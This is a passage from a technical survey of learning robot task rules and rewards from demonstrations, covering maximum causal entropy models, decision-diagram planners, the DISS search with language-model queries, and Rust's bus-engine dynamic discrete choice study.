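With few demonstrations, however, luck matters. Suppose the only demonstration shows an agent that gambled and won, and the only feature is money. The demonstrated total is 2 and the expected total is 0, so the gradient is 2 at every weight, and the learner would raise the weight on money forever. But the agent's choice is no evidence that it wants money, because the model gives the gamble a probability of 50 percent at any weight. The luck term has a derivative of −2, so including it correctly brings the gradient to zero.

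Gleave and Toyer warn that dropping the luck terms is only an approximation when the data are finite. A learner can keep these terms and still treat the planner as a black box. The derivative of each luck term is the probability-weighted average of the feature expectations from every state the action could have led to, minus the feature expectations from the state it did lead to. The learner can compute this by running the planner from each of those states, including the ones the demonstration never reached.

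### Why a robot's task can depend on its history

*Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) uses the causal model to work out what a robot is trying to do. The robot moves on an eight-by-eight grid. It can try to go up, down, left or right, but with probability 1/32 it slips and goes left instead. Its task is to reach a yellow recharging tile within ten steps while avoiding red lava tiles. If it steps in blue water, it must also dry off on a brown tile before it recharges.

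A task specification is a yes-or-no rule over whole paths, and this task consists of three such rules: avoid lava, recharge, and don't recharge while wet. In the earlier paper *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2017), Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues show why one might prefer rules to numerical rewards. They fitted an ordinary maximum entropy reward to demonstrations of the lava and recharging rules. An agent optimising this reward, with a discount factor of 0.69, avoided the lava and recharged. When they removed one recharging tile, the agent went through the lava under the same reward. A numerical reward weighs the penalty for touching lava against other rewards, so a change in the map can make a path through lava score highest, whereas under a rule any such path fails.

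The drying rule makes planning harder because the robot's position doesn't show whether it has succeeded. A robot on a recharging tile has succeeded if it is dry and failed if it is wet. Someone who knew the task could add "wet" to the description of the state, but the learner isn't given the task, so it has no way to determine in advance which parts of the past to record.

Each state could record the robot's complete history. These histories form a tree that can branch eight ways at each step, because the robot has four actions with up to two outcomes each. After ten steps, the tree can have about a billion endings. The soft Bellman equations work on this tree in principle. Endings that satisfy the rule get a reward of θ and all others get zero. The planner then works back to the root, averaging over outcomes where the robot might slip and taking the soft maximum where it chooses an action.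 But five more steps would multiply the number of endings by more than 30,000.

### Compressing the tree

Much of the tree is redundant. Once the robot has touched lava, for example, nothing it does later can make the path succeed, so all later branches are alike. Two histories that end with a dry robot on the same tile at the same time also have identical futures.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia remove this redundancy with a binary decision diagram, a kind of flow chart made of yes-or-no questions. It merges identical subtrees and deletes any question whose answer makes no difference. They encode the robot's actions and the chance outcomes as bits. Choosing among four actions takes two bits. A slip with probability 1/32 is as likely as five fair coins all landing heads, so chance takes five bits per step. Ten steps therefore take 70 questions, which follow the order in which the robot's choices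 and the chance outcomes occur. Taking the soft maximum or the average one bit at a time gives the same result as taking it over all the options at once.

The deleted questions need a correction because the causal model gives a bonus for free choices. If all four actions lead to the same value α, their soft maximum is α + ln 4, so skipping three such choices requires adding 3 ln 4, or about 4.16. Skipped coin tosses need no correction because averaging equal values gives the same value.

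The size of the diagram has an upper limit:

size ≤ τ (log₂|A| + q) × 2^q × |A| × |S| × |M|

where τ is the number of steps, |A| the number of actions, q the number of coins per step and |S| the number of positions. |M| is the number of situations that a program checking the rule must distinguish, such as "wet" or "already in lava". The limit is proportional to τ. At any moment the future depends only on where the robot is, how far it has got with the rule, and which bits of the current step are already settled. The number of such combinations doesn't grow with time, so each extra step adds at most a fixed number of questions.

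For this grid the limit is 573,440 × |M|, but the diagram for the full task has only 577 nodes. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia point out that a plain table of times, positions, actions and progress would also grow linearly, with 2,560 × |M| entries. The diagram is smaller because it removes symmetries that the table leaves in. They build it by combining small diagrams for the grid and the rule, which avoids writing out the tree. The advantage would disappear if checking the rule required remembering the whole history.

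### Finding the rationality coefficient

The reward θ for success is the rationality coefficient. At θ = 0 the robot acts at random, and as θ grows it increasingly chooses the actions most likely to lead to success. For each candidate rule, the learner must find the θ at which the modelled robot satisfies the rule as often as the demonstrations do.

The chance of success always rises with θ, so the learner can find the right value by bisection. For a robot with just two actions, one that always succeeds and one that always fails, the success rate is exp(θ) / (1 + exp(θ)). Suppose the demonstrated rate is five in six, or 83 percent. The learner tries θ = 2 and gets 88 percent, which is too high, then tries 1 and gets 73 percent, which is too low. Trying 1.5 gives 82 percent, still too low, so the answer lies between 1.5 and 2. Each further query halves the interval, which closes in on ln 5,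 about 1.61. The learner needs only one number per query from the planner, and no gradient.

Because the learner fits θ separately for each rule, it doesn't matter whether success nominally earns 1 point or 100.

### Eight candidate tasks

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia gave the learner six demonstrations of the full task, five of which succeeded. In the sixth, the robot kept slipping to the left and ran out of time to dry off. They didn't tell the learner which one had failed. For each candidate task, the learner computed the log-likelihood of the six demonstrations relative to "no task", under which the robot acts at random.

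| Candidate task | Nodes in the diagram | Relative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| No task | 1 | 0 |
| Avoid lava | 1,797 | −22 |
| Recharge | 1,628 | 5 |
| Don't recharge while wet | 850 | −10 |
| Avoid lava and recharge | 523 | 4 |
| Avoid lava and don't recharge while wet | 1,913 | −2 |
| Recharge, but not while wet | 1,842 | 15 |
| All three rules (the true task) | 577 | 27 |

The true task scores 27 and the runner-up 15. The scores are natural logarithms, so the demonstrations are about 160,000 times as probable under the true task as under the runner-up. The learner ranked the true task first despite the failed attempt.

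The score for a combination of rules isn't the sum of their separate scores. On its own, "Avoid lava" scores worse than random behaviour, yet adding it to the other two rules raises the score by 12. One likely reason is that a robot with no other aim could stay well away from the lava, while a robot that also has to recharge may need to pass near it.

Building each diagram took two seconds or less. But the researchers had chosen the eight candidates by hand, and the true task was among them. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte et al., 2021) later searched far larger sets of tasks using a maximum entropy planner as a black box.

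### Learning from a single failure

In another test, the learner saw only one failed demonstration. The robot was heading for a yellow tile and trying to avoid the red ones, but it was knocked off course, touched red and never reached yellow. A person watching would probably guess what it had meant to do.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia compared the causal model with the 2017 study's model, which has no causal restriction. They allowed 15 steps, kept the slip probability at 1/32, and set the robot's usual success rate to 90 percent. The learner couldn't have estimated that rate, since the only attempt it saw had failed.

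The causal model made the true task more than three times as likely as "avoid lava", "recharge" or no task at all. If all four had started out equally probable, the true task would have a probability of more than one half. The older model gave relative log-likelihoods of −2.83 for "avoid lava", −3.16 for "recharge" and −3.17 for the true task. It therefore ranked the true task last of the three, and all three below random behaviour.

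The formula in the 2017 study explains the reversal. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues score a failed demonstration, relative to random behaviour, by the ratio

(chance that the demonstrator fails) / (chance that random actions fail)

The ratio used to rank the candidate rules doesn't include the robot's actions. It is the demonstrator's failure rate divided by the failure rate of random actions. Suppose random actions break an easy rule 70 percent of the time and a strict rule 90 percent of the time. If the demonstrator fails 10 percent of the time on each, the ratio is 1/7 for the easy rule and 1/9 for the strict one. When a demonstration breaks every candidate rule, the strictest rule, which was the true task in this test, must therefore rank last.

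The 2017 formula is attractive because it needs no planner. The learner only has to estimate how often random actions satisfy each rule, which avoids the tree of histories. The causal model needs the planner because it scores each action by what the robot could expect from it at the time. A step towards the yellow tile is evidence for the true task even if the robot then slips. The slip itself is not evidence for or against any task, because it has the same probability under all of them.

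## Learning a robot's task rules with a black-box planner

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia ranked a list of eight candidate tasks, but usually nobody has such a list, and there are infinitely many possible tasks. Vazquez-Chanlatte et al. designed Demonstration Informed Specification Search (DISS) to find the candidates as well as rank them. It uses two black boxes, a maximum entropy planner and a program that finds rules to fit a set of labelled examples.

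The robot moves on an eight-by-eight grid much like the earlier one, except that the wind now pushes it down with probability 1/32. In the main demonstration, it tries to move left and slips into water. It then goes to a drying tile and heads down, although there was a shorter route straight from the water to a recharging tile.

An observer who knows only that the robot must avoid lava and recharge would find this detour odd. The observer might guess that the shorter route would have counted as a failure, because a wet robot must dry off before it recharges. DISS automates this reasoning by looking for the point where the robot's behaviour is hard to explain, selecting a path that the current rule may misclassify, and searching for a simple rule that classifies that path correctly.

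### Rules as automata

The taxi model learns by changing its weights in small steps. A rule can't change slightly, because it either requires drying or it doesn't, and one edit can turn infinitely many successful paths into failures. The learner therefore has no derivative to use in choosing an edit. According to Vazquez-Chanlatte et al., this is why most earlier methods listed rules one by one, or made random edits and kept the ones that helped.

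DISS can work with several kinds of rule, but its experiments use deterministic finite automata. An automaton has a finite set of states, an alphabet of input symbols, a start state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function that gives the next state for each state and symbol. It reads a sequence one symbol at a time and accepts the sequence if the last symbol leaves it in an accepting state. In the grid, the symbols are tile types, and an accepted sequence is a successful attempt at the task.

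If an attempt ends with the first recharge, the robot's task needs four states:

| Present state | Lava | Water | Drying tile | Recharging tile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry (start) | Failed | Wet | Dry | Done |
| Wet | Failed | Wet | Dry | Failed |

Once the automaton enters Done or Failed, it stays there, and Done is the only accepting state. The sequence "water, drying tile, recharging tile" takes the automaton through Wet and Dry to Done. Without the drying tile, it ends in Failed. A task without the drying rule needs only three states, because it doesn't matter whether the robot is wet. So a learner that finds the four-state automaton has also learned that it must remember whether the robot is wet.

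With four states and four types of tile, there are about 69 billion ways to fill in every entry of an automaton's transition table and choose its accepting states. The learner has to run the planner again to score each automaton. *Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, 2022), a doctoral thesis that develops DISS further, reports that this took 4 to 10 seconds per automaton. At 4 seconds each, scoring them all would take more than a thousand years, even after removing those that differ only in the names of their states.

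### Paths that leave the demonstrations

DISS first merges the demonstrations into a prefix tree, in which demonstrations that start the same way share a branch until they diverge. Each node represents the beginning of at least one demonstration. At some nodes the robot chooses an action, and at others the outcome is random.

Any other path the robot could have taken follows this tree and then leaves it. The last node it shares with the tree is the path's pivot. For the shortcut, the pivot is the moment when the robot stood in the water and chose where to go next. A path can also pivot at the end of a demonstration and continue past it, which matters when the recording stops early.

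A single number, the pivot value, summarises all the paths that leave the tree at one node. It comes from the soft Bellman equations. At a node where the robot chooses, the pivot value is

v = ln Σ exp Q(a)

where the sum runs over the actions that no demonstration takes there. At a node where chance decides, it is the average value of the outcomes that no demonstration contains.

In an example from the thesis, a robot has three actions, each with a value of 1, and the demonstration shows one of them. The pivot value of the other two is ln(e + e) = 1.69. Combining this with the value of the demonstrated action gives ln(exp(1.69) + exp(1)) = 2.10, which is also the soft maximum over all three actions. The robot therefore takes the demonstrated action with probability exp(1 − 2.10), or one third.

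The rule affects the probability of the demonstrations only through these pivot values. A 15-step demonstration has about 30 of them, while the full tree of 15-step histories can have 35 trillion endings.

### Differentiating the surprise

The surprise of a rule is the negative logarithm of the probability of the demonstrations, assuming that the robot was trying to satisfy that rule. It has no derivative with respect to the rule, but it does have one with respect to the pivot values. Vazquez-Chanlatte et al. call the surprise, written as a function of the pivot values, the proxy surprise:

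h(v) = −Σ n(i, j) ln P(i → j)

Here n(i, j) is the number of demonstrations that go from node i to the next node j. The derivative with respect to the pivot value at node k is

∂h/∂v(k) = Σ n(i, j) [ p(i, k) − p(j, k) ]

where the sum covers only the steps at which the robot chose an action, and p(x, k) is the probability that a robot starting at node x leaves the tree at node k.

The formula follows from the soft Bellman equations. The logarithm of an action's probability is the value of the node it leads to, j, minus the value of the node where the robot chose it, i. If v(k) rises slightly, the value of an earlier node x rises by p(x, k) times as much, because the change affects only the paths from x that leave at k. The surprise is the negative of the logarithm, so its derivative is p(i, k) minus p(j, k).

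Suppose a robot takes an action worth 0 when the alternatives have a pivot value of 1. The action it took has probability exp(0) / (exp(0) + exp(1)) = 0.27, and the surprise is −ln 0.27 = 1.31. Before choosing, the robot has a 0.73 chance of leaving the tree at this node. After choosing the demonstrated action, it can no longer leave there, so the gradient is 0.73 − 0 = 0.73. Because the gradient is positive, a lower pivot value would make the demonstration less surprising.

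Now suppose the alternative is worth 1 because it leads to a success, which earns a reward of 1. If the learner marks that path as a failure, its value falls to 0. Both actions then have a probability of one half, and the surprise falls to 0.69.

The learner could also reduce the surprise by raising the value of the node that the demonstrated action leads to, where the gradient is 0.27 − 1 = −0.73. If the demonstrated path succeeds and the alternative fails, the robot takes the demonstrated action with probability 0.73, and the surprise is only 0.31.

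Outcomes that didn't happen also affect the gradient. When the robot tried to move left and slipped, it had a 31/32 chance of not slipping. If no demonstration contains that outcome, the gradient for it is negative, because trying to move left makes more sense if the robot could have succeeded from the tile on the left.

### From a gradient to a label

DISS uses the gradient only to decide which path to relabel. It doesn't follow the gradient downhill, because it can only change the rule and can't set the pivot values directly. Another reason, according to the thesis, is that a learner that minimised the proxy surprise could fit the demonstrations too closely and ignore how complicated the rule had become.

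The learner picks a pivot and uses the planner to sample a path that leaves the tree at that pivot. If the gradient is positive, the learner samples a path that succeeds under the current rule and labels it a failure. If the gradient is negative, it samples a failing path and labels it a success. Vazquez-Chanlatte et al. prove that removing a path from the successes always lowers the value at its pivot, and adding one always raises it. The learner also checks that at least one rule still fits all its labels.

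If the current rule in the grid is "avoid lava and recharge", the gradient is positive and largest at the point where the robot ignores the shortcut. The shortcut is a likely path from there and succeeds under the current rule, so DISS labels it a failure. Sampling from the planner's policy is useful because more likely paths have a larger effect on the pivot value.

The published formula for choosing a pivot appears to have the wrong sign. It reads

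P(pivot i) ∝ exp(−|∂h/∂v(i)| / β)

where β controls how strongly the choice depends on the gradient. The minus sign favours the smallest gradients, but the grid example selects the largest one. In the thesis, Vazquez-Chanlatte prints the formula without the minus sign and explains that a large gradient suggests a mislabelled path. The minus sign is therefore almost certainly a misprint. With β at 1/500, the value in the published experiments, it would ruin the method. Without the minus sign, a pivot with a gradient of 0.73 is about 150 times as likely as one with 0.72, and with it those odds are reversed.

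### Searching when the labels may be wrong

The labels go to the second black box, which returns a rule that fits them. Vazquez-Chanlatte et al. adapted an existing program that uses a SAT solver, a tool that checks whether a set of yes-or-no constraints can all hold at once. The program lists the 20 smallest automata that fit, and DISS picks one at random, favouring smaller ones. Labelling "water, recharging tile" a failure and "water, drying tile, recharging tile" a success is enough to rule out "avoid lava and recharge".

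DISS scores each rule by its energy:

U(rule) = size(rule) + θ × surprise(rule)

The size is the length of the rule written in binary, and θ weights the surprise. A rule's probability is proportional to exp(−U), so shorter rules start out more probable. Without the size term, the learner could favour a rule that accepts the demonstrated paths and little else.

The search uses simulated annealing, an optimisation method that accepts some changes for the worse early on to avoid getting stuck. A new rule with lower energy always replaces the current one. A rule with higher energy replaces it with probability exp(−ΔU / T), where ΔU is the increase in energy and T is a "temperature". T starts at about 100 and falls by 1 in each iteration. A rule whose energy is higher by 10 has a 91 percent chance of acceptance at the start, 40 percent after 90 iterations, and almost none after 100. Every ten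 iterations, the search returns to one of the better rules it has found.

This caution is necessary because the labels are guesses. The thesis compares DISS with methods for writing programs automatically, which use a checker to find a definite counterexample to each faulty program, whereas DISS has no such checker. In the later version, the search also randomly drops labels with probability 1/20, and useful ones tend to come back.

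The pseudocode in both publications has two further slips. It resets the search to the highest-energy rule instead of a low-energy one, and its acceptance test makes worse rules more likely to pass. The text describes both steps correctly.

### What the planner supplies

DISS uses two outputs of the planner, the probability of each action along the demonstrations and a set of continuations sampled from a chosen pivot. The learner can compute the surprise and its gradient from the action probabilities and the known chance of slipping, so it never has to get the pivot values from the planner. If the planner also outputs each action's chance of leading to success, DISS can sample paths with the right label more quickly, but it works without this.

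The learner doesn't need the planner's internal tables or derivatives, or the average feature counts that the taxi model requires. Vazquez-Chanlatte argues that DISS would work unchanged in a continuous world because it uses action probabilities only at points on the demonstrations. But all the experiments in the thesis are on a grid.

The planner must be a maximum entropy planner because the gradient formula depends on the soft Bellman equations. An inaccurate planner would probably harm the ranking of rules more than the search for them, because the search can recover from a bad label, while an error in the surprise directly changes the energy used to rank the rules.

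### Two experiments on the grid

In the two-path experiment, the learner received two complete demonstrations, one that went straight to a recharging tile and one that included the slip and the detour. It wasn't told whether either had succeeded, and it could return any automaton over the four types of tile. In the one-path experiment, it received only the detour, cut off before the robot recharged, but it was told that the task included avoiding lava and recharging.

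Both experiments used the decision-diagram planner with a horizon of 15 steps. The researchers gave surprise a weight of 1 and fixed the rationality coefficient at 10, because they had only one or two demonstrations. Choosing the coefficient to produce a success rate close to 80 percent gave nearly identical results. They also removed blank tiles from the labelled paths and merged repeated ones, which favours automata that don't count. For example, "water, water, blank, drying tile" became "water, drying tile".

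They compared DISS with two other searches. Enumeration tried automata in order of size. The random-pivot version of DISS chose pivots without using the size of the gradient, but still used its sign to choose the label. In both experiments, DISS found lower-energy automata in fewer iterations than either alternative. It needed fewer than six iterations to find a probable automaton in the one-path experiment. In the two-path experiment, the energy fell sharply at iteration 15, when the search found an automaton in which a robot can't recover from touching lava.

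| Running time | DISS | Random pivots | Enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-path experiment | 542 s | 764 s | 617 s |
| One-path experiment | 353 s | 464 s | 820 s |

Planning took up most of the running time of all three methods. DISS took 12 percent less time than enumeration in the two-path experiment and 57 percent less in the one-path experiment. Vazquez-Chanlatte et al. preferred to count iterations because they thought comparing running times would favor DISS. DISS often returned to automata it had already tried, while enumeration had to build more planners.

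For his thesis, Vazquez-Chanlatte repeated the experiments with size weighted only 1/50 as much as surprise. The true automaton has a size of about 40 by the thesis's measure, so its size added only 0.8 to its energy. He took the median of five runs at each setting of β. When the gradient strongly guided the choice of pivot, DISS found a lowest-energy automaton in 10 to 30 iterations in the two-path experiment. In the one-path experiment it typically needed one or two iterations, compared with 13 for enumeration, although here the learner also knew two tile sequences that counted as successes. The search tended to slow down as the gradient's influence weakened, which suggests that the gradient helped.

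The best automata in both experiments included the drying rule but differed from the true task on sequences that the robot had little opportunity to produce in 15 steps on this grid. Many of these automata had exactly the same energy, so a longer search wouldn't have helped.

### Limits of the method

No search method can distinguish two tasks that lead to the same behaviour in the available workspace. If the grid contains no lava, the robot's path can't show that it avoids lava. The learner would need prior knowledge or demonstrations from another grid.

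DISS can also go wrong when two actions are interchangeable. Suppose two buttons open the same door, and the robot presses the left one and walks through. The right button is an alternative the robot didn't press, so the gradient points towards making the paths that follow it fail. Once the robot has pressed the left button, the gradient may point towards making the paths that follow succeed. But the same paths follow both buttons, so DISS can label a good path as a failure. Vazquez-Chanlatte et al. warn that this can seriously degrade performance. They therefore treat all actions and outcomes in the demonstrations as equivalent at first, and separate two of them only when a rule tried so far gives them different values.

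The rules can refer only to the four types of tile, which the researchers defined in advance. An automaton over these tiles could not express a rule such as avoiding people or noisy places. Vazquez-Chanlatte et al. leave larger sets of symbols and faster planners to future work.

### Later uses and alternatives

*Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations* (Lauffer, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2022) replaced the program that fits rules to labels with one that looks for several small automata, all of which must accept a path. One could deal with lava, for example, and another with drying. On the same grid problem, this version of DISS recovered the demonstrated task exactly, which the single-automaton version had not. It guessed fewer than 60 labels and took about as long.

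The improvement came from measuring simplicity differently. Two small automata can be shorter to write down than one equivalent automaton. In another example from the same study, a task with two ordering rules needs nine states as a single automaton. A learner that measures size by the parts will therefore favour combinations of rules that would count as complicated as a single automaton. *Efficient Decomposition Identification of Deterministic Finite Automata from Examples* (2025) builds on this approach and favours sets of automata with fewer states, but it learns from labelled examples, not demonstrations.

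Vazquez-Chanlatte also uses DISS in the thesis as a simulated student. A teaching program starts with two demonstrations of a task and runs DISS to find which wrong rules a student might infer from them. It then searches for demonstrations that make those rules less probable, and repeats the process up to three times. Across the five tasks he tested, ordinary demonstrations generally showed which tiles to visit and which to avoid, but gave little evidence of conditional rules such as drying off after getting wet. The teaching demonstrations did show these rules, often by including a slip. When a robot slips into water and then dries off, the demonstration shows that it got wet by accident and that being wet matters.

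Other researchers learn automata from demonstrations without using a planner. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2024) groups the states experts often visit into sub-goals and counts how often one sub-goal follows another. *LATMOS* (Zhan, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network to distinguish successful sequences from artificial failures, which it creates by cutting off a successful sequence and continuing it with random observations.

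These methods don't need a model of how actions can fail, so they are easier to apply to camera images or a real robot arm. But they can't use the evidence that made the detour informative. An expert may never take a shortcut because it breaks a rule or because no shortcut exists, and counts of sub-goals would be the same in both cases. A planner can show that the shortcut was available and that a robot without the drying rule would probably have taken it.

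### Adding a language model

People can often describe part of a task in words. In *L\*LM*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2024) combine DISS with a language model that reads such a description. When they asked a language model to write an automaton directly, its structure seemed random. They therefore ask the model only whether particular sequences satisfy the task, and it must end each answer with "yes", "no" or "unsure".

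To choose a question, the learner finds two of the smallest automata that fit its labels and picks a sequence that only one of them accepts. A "yes" or "no" becomes a new label, and "unsure" adds nothing. After a fixed number of questions, the learner passes its smallest automaton to DISS. DISS calculates the energy, guesses another label from the demonstrations, and the cycle repeats. The language model's answers can't change a label that the learner already has.

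Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested this on the grid with two demonstrations and the language model Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. They allowed between 0 and 32 questions per iteration. With no questions, which is DISS alone, the search never reached an energy as low as the true automaton's within the allowed iterations. More questions generally led to lower energy, and many runs found exactly the right automaton.

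The description wasn't enough without the demonstrations. Even when it contained all three rules, the search needed 5 to 15 iterations of DISS to find a good automaton. When the researchers replaced the drying rule with "unknown", the results hardly changed, since DISS could infer the rule from the demonstrations. Letting the model answer "unsure" helped. Without that option, it often wrote in its reasoning that it didn't know the answer and then gave a definite one anyway.

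They also tried L\*, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning automata, which gave the system its name. It did no better than the method above, and often did worse. Many of its questions did little to identify the right small automaton, and each gave the language model another chance to make a mistake. L\* also can't handle "unsure" answers, so the researchers converted them to "no".

In their revised paper, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2025) added a test without demonstrations. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo seven simple rules about sequences of ones and zeros and asked 30 questions about each. The error rate ranged from 3 to 100 percent, with a median of 33 percent. For the rule "no three zeros in a row", 18 of the 30 answers were wrong. Oddly, the two models produced identical counts. Both models are old, so these figures don't indicate how well current ones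 would do.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues report that allowing "unsure" as an answer cut the error rate by up to 10 percent, but their tables list the same number of wrong answers with and without the option. The models gave one to three extra "unsure" answers per rule, so the errors were a smaller share of a larger total. The option was more useful on the grid, where the language model had no information about how the robot moved and sometimes had an incomplete description.

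Asking the same question repeatedly doesn't necessarily correct these errors. In *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query*, Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini 30 times whether each of a set of binary numbers was a multiple of three. For several numbers, most of the answers were wrong, so a majority vote would have been wrong too. Their algorithm, CAPAL, tolerates such errors, but it needs reliable counterexamples whenever its automaton is wrong. The labels that DISS guesses would not meet this condition.

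The two groups also got different results from having the language model write code. In the L\*LM experiments, the model's programs never helped find an adequate automaton. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues found that the model made a superficial decision about the sequence and spent most of its effort on writing the program. Chen and colleagues have the model write one checking program per task and use it for every question, and they report that this lowers the error rate.

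*CEDAR* (2026) applies CAPAL to agents in the game Minecraft, using counterexamples supplied by one of the researchers. The researcher gave eight for the rule "sleep at night", five for "mine only at night" and four for "stay in the windswept forest". A mistaken counterexample could lead CAPAL to learn the wrong rule, and because only one person provided them, the study couldn't measure how often people would disagree.

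## Bus engine replacement and what choices reveal about rewards

Economists used planners to infer goals from behaviour before Ng and Russell posed the problem in machine learning. *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987), published thirteen years earlier, studies how Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the city buses of Madison, Wisconsin, decided each month which engines to replace. Rust wanted to infer the costs Zurcher was weighing. His study helped found dynamic discrete choice, the branch of economics that infers preferences from a series of choices among a few options.

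Zurcher gave Rust the records of 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985, with monthly odometer readings and a diary of repairs. Zurcher replaced engines after about five years and 200,000 miles on average, but he replaced some after 82,400 miles and others after 387,300. Rust fitted his model to the 104 newest buses, which gave him 8,156 monthly decisions.

According to the records, replacing an engine cost $9,499 on the most recently bought buses and $7,513 on the 1975 buses. Yet Zurcher replaced the more expensive engines 57,600 miles earlier on average.

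### The nested fixed point method

Each month in the model, Zurcher either keeps the engine and pays a running cost that rises with its mileage, or pays to replace it and the mileage goes back to zero. Rust divided mileage into 90 brackets of 5,000 miles, which are the states of the decision process. A planner can then compute when replacing the engine is worth the cost.

Such a planner would always return a rule to keep the engine until it reaches a certain mileage and then replace it. No single mileage threshold fits replacements at both 82,400 and 387,300 miles. Rust could have added random errors to the planner's decisions, but he thought it inconsistent to compute those decisions as if Zurcher chose optimally, now and in future, and then fit the data as if he didn't.

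Rust added a random shock to the payoff of each option, which Zurcher sees before choosing but Rust never sees. A failed component might lower the payoff of keeping the engine, and a workshop with no free bay might lower the payoff of replacing it. Zurcher always takes the better option, but his choices look random to someone who sees only the odometer.

The nested fixed point method fits this model with two loops:

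- **The inner loop** takes a guess at the costs and solves Zurcher's planning problem. It finds the value of each mileage bracket by solving an equation in which the values appear on both sides, and its solution is the "fixed point" of the name. The values give the probability of replacement at each mileage.
- **The outer loop** computes how probable Zurcher's actual decisions are under those probabilities, adjusts the costs to make them more probable, and calls the inner loop again.

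On an IBM PC, each round took about four minutes, of which the planner used one. The outer loop needs only choice probabilities from the planner, so the planner could be a black box. To save time, Rust's solver also computed the derivatives of the values with respect to the costs, which the outer loop used to adjust its cost estimates. With a black-box planner, he could have estimated these derivatives by changing each cost slightly and planning again, but this would have required more calls to the planner.

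### What the estimates imply

Rust set the monthly discount factor at 0.9999, so Zurcher cares about next year almost as much as this month. For the 1975 buses, the estimated replacement cost is 10.08 units, and the monthly running cost rises by 0.0023 units with every 5,000 miles. The spread of the shocks sets the unit, and its dollar value can't be worked out from choices alone. The actual replacement cost was $7,513, so one unit is worth about $746, and running costs rise by about $1.70 a month for every 5,000 miles.

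Rust reports that running costs for the newer buses rise by $3.75, although his printed estimates work out nearer to $3.90. Zurcher evidently replaced the expensive engines sooner because he thought their running costs rose more than twice as fast.

Rust also fitted a version of the model in which Zurcher is short-sighted, with a discount factor of zero. Such a manager replaces an engine only when this month's costs justify it. For this version to explain the same decisions on the 1975 buses, running costs would have to rise by about $70 a month for every 5,000 miles, which Rust found implausible.

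The far-sighted model also fitted better. For all 104 buses, if the manager were short-sighted, a difference in fit this large would occur by chance about four times in ten thousand. For the 1975 buses alone, the evidence was weaker, with a p-value of 0.053. In *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, Ferrall (2021) rebuilt the data from the raw files, found that about ten monthly readings had changed category, and got 0.078. The full replication covers 12 estimates and six tests of short-sightedness, and its p-values are essentially the same as the originals, according to the paper's data archive.

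Rust also showed the agent himself, Zurcher, several curves of replacement probability against mileage. Zurcher picked the ones that level off at 7 or 8 percent a month after 350,000 miles. Those curves came from the cost functions that Rust preferred.

### How shocks produce softmax choices

Rust's shocks follow the type 1 extreme value distribution, also called the Gumbel distribution. The probability that a shock is below z is exp(−exp(−z)). Write Q(a) for the value of option a without its shock. The best option has a total value below m only if every option does, so

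P(best ≤ m) = Π exp(−exp(Q(a) − m)) = exp(−exp(V − m))

with

V = ln Σ exp Q(a)

The value of the best option therefore has the same distribution as V plus a single shock. Rust centres the shocks so that they average zero, so V is the average value of choosing the best option. V is also the soft maximum from the soft Bellman equations.

The choice probabilities follow from the same result. Compare option a with the best of the others, whose value is a shock shifted by V(others). The difference between two independent Gumbel shocks has a logistic distribution, so

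P(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(V(others) − Q(a))) = exp Q(a) / Σ exp Q

These are the probabilities of the maximum causal entropy policy. Ziebart and colleagues derived them by looking for the least committed prediction, and Rust by assuming an optimal agent with hidden information.

The derivation requires an independent shock for every listed option. Listing the ring road twice therefore gives the driver two chances of a good shock on it, which raises the probability that the driver takes it, as in the maximum entropy model.

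### Hidden information or an uncertain modeller

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find that the two research traditions use nearly identical models under these assumptions but explain the randomness differently. In dynamic discrete choice, the agent always has a definite best action, and its choices look random because the observer lacks some of the facts. In inverse reinforcement learning, as Rawat and Rust describe it, the agent gets a reward for being unpredictable. They object that it isn't clear why anyone would care about the entropy of their own behaviour.

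Pitombeira-Neto, Santos and colleagues (2021), in *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar objection about drivers, whom they tracked with 272 roadside sensors in Fortaleza, Brazil. They argue that drivers choose roads using information about them that the sensors can't record, rather than by chance.

The objection doesn't apply to the derivation from Jaynes's principle, where the uncertainty is the modeller's and the driver need not want to be unpredictable. But that derivation doesn't explain what the entropy bonus is worth to the driver, whereas the hidden-information reading does. When the agent chooses option a, that option's shock averages −ln P(a), because people tend to choose an option when its shock is good. Suppose Zurcher replaces engines of a certain mileage in 20 percent of months. The chosen option's shock averages 1.61 in the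 months when he replaces and 0.22 in the months when he doesn't, for an overall average of 0.50, which equals the entropy of an 80/20 choice.

The two readings predict the same choices, but the difference between them matters to anyone who wants to take over the decision. A computer that replaced 20 percent of these engines at random would match Zurcher's record. If he was responding to hidden facts, the computer would lose the 0.50 a month that he gained by choosing the right moments. If the randomness reflects only the modeller's ignorance, the record can't be used to work out what the computer would lose.

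Rust could partly test his version, which assumes that, given the mileage, each month's shocks are independent of earlier ones. If so, last month's decision should add nothing to the mileage in predicting this month's. He found no strong evidence against this for the 1975 buses (p = 0.15), but the evidence against it was clear for the newer buses (p = 0.004). He suspected that lasting differences between individual buses were the cause. The maximum causal entropy policy would fail in the same way, since it gives the same probabilities.

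### Reading values from choice frequencies

The softmax formula also works backwards. Dividing the probability of one action by that of another cancels the sum in the denominator, and taking logarithms leaves

ln [ π(a | s) / π(b | s) ] = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)

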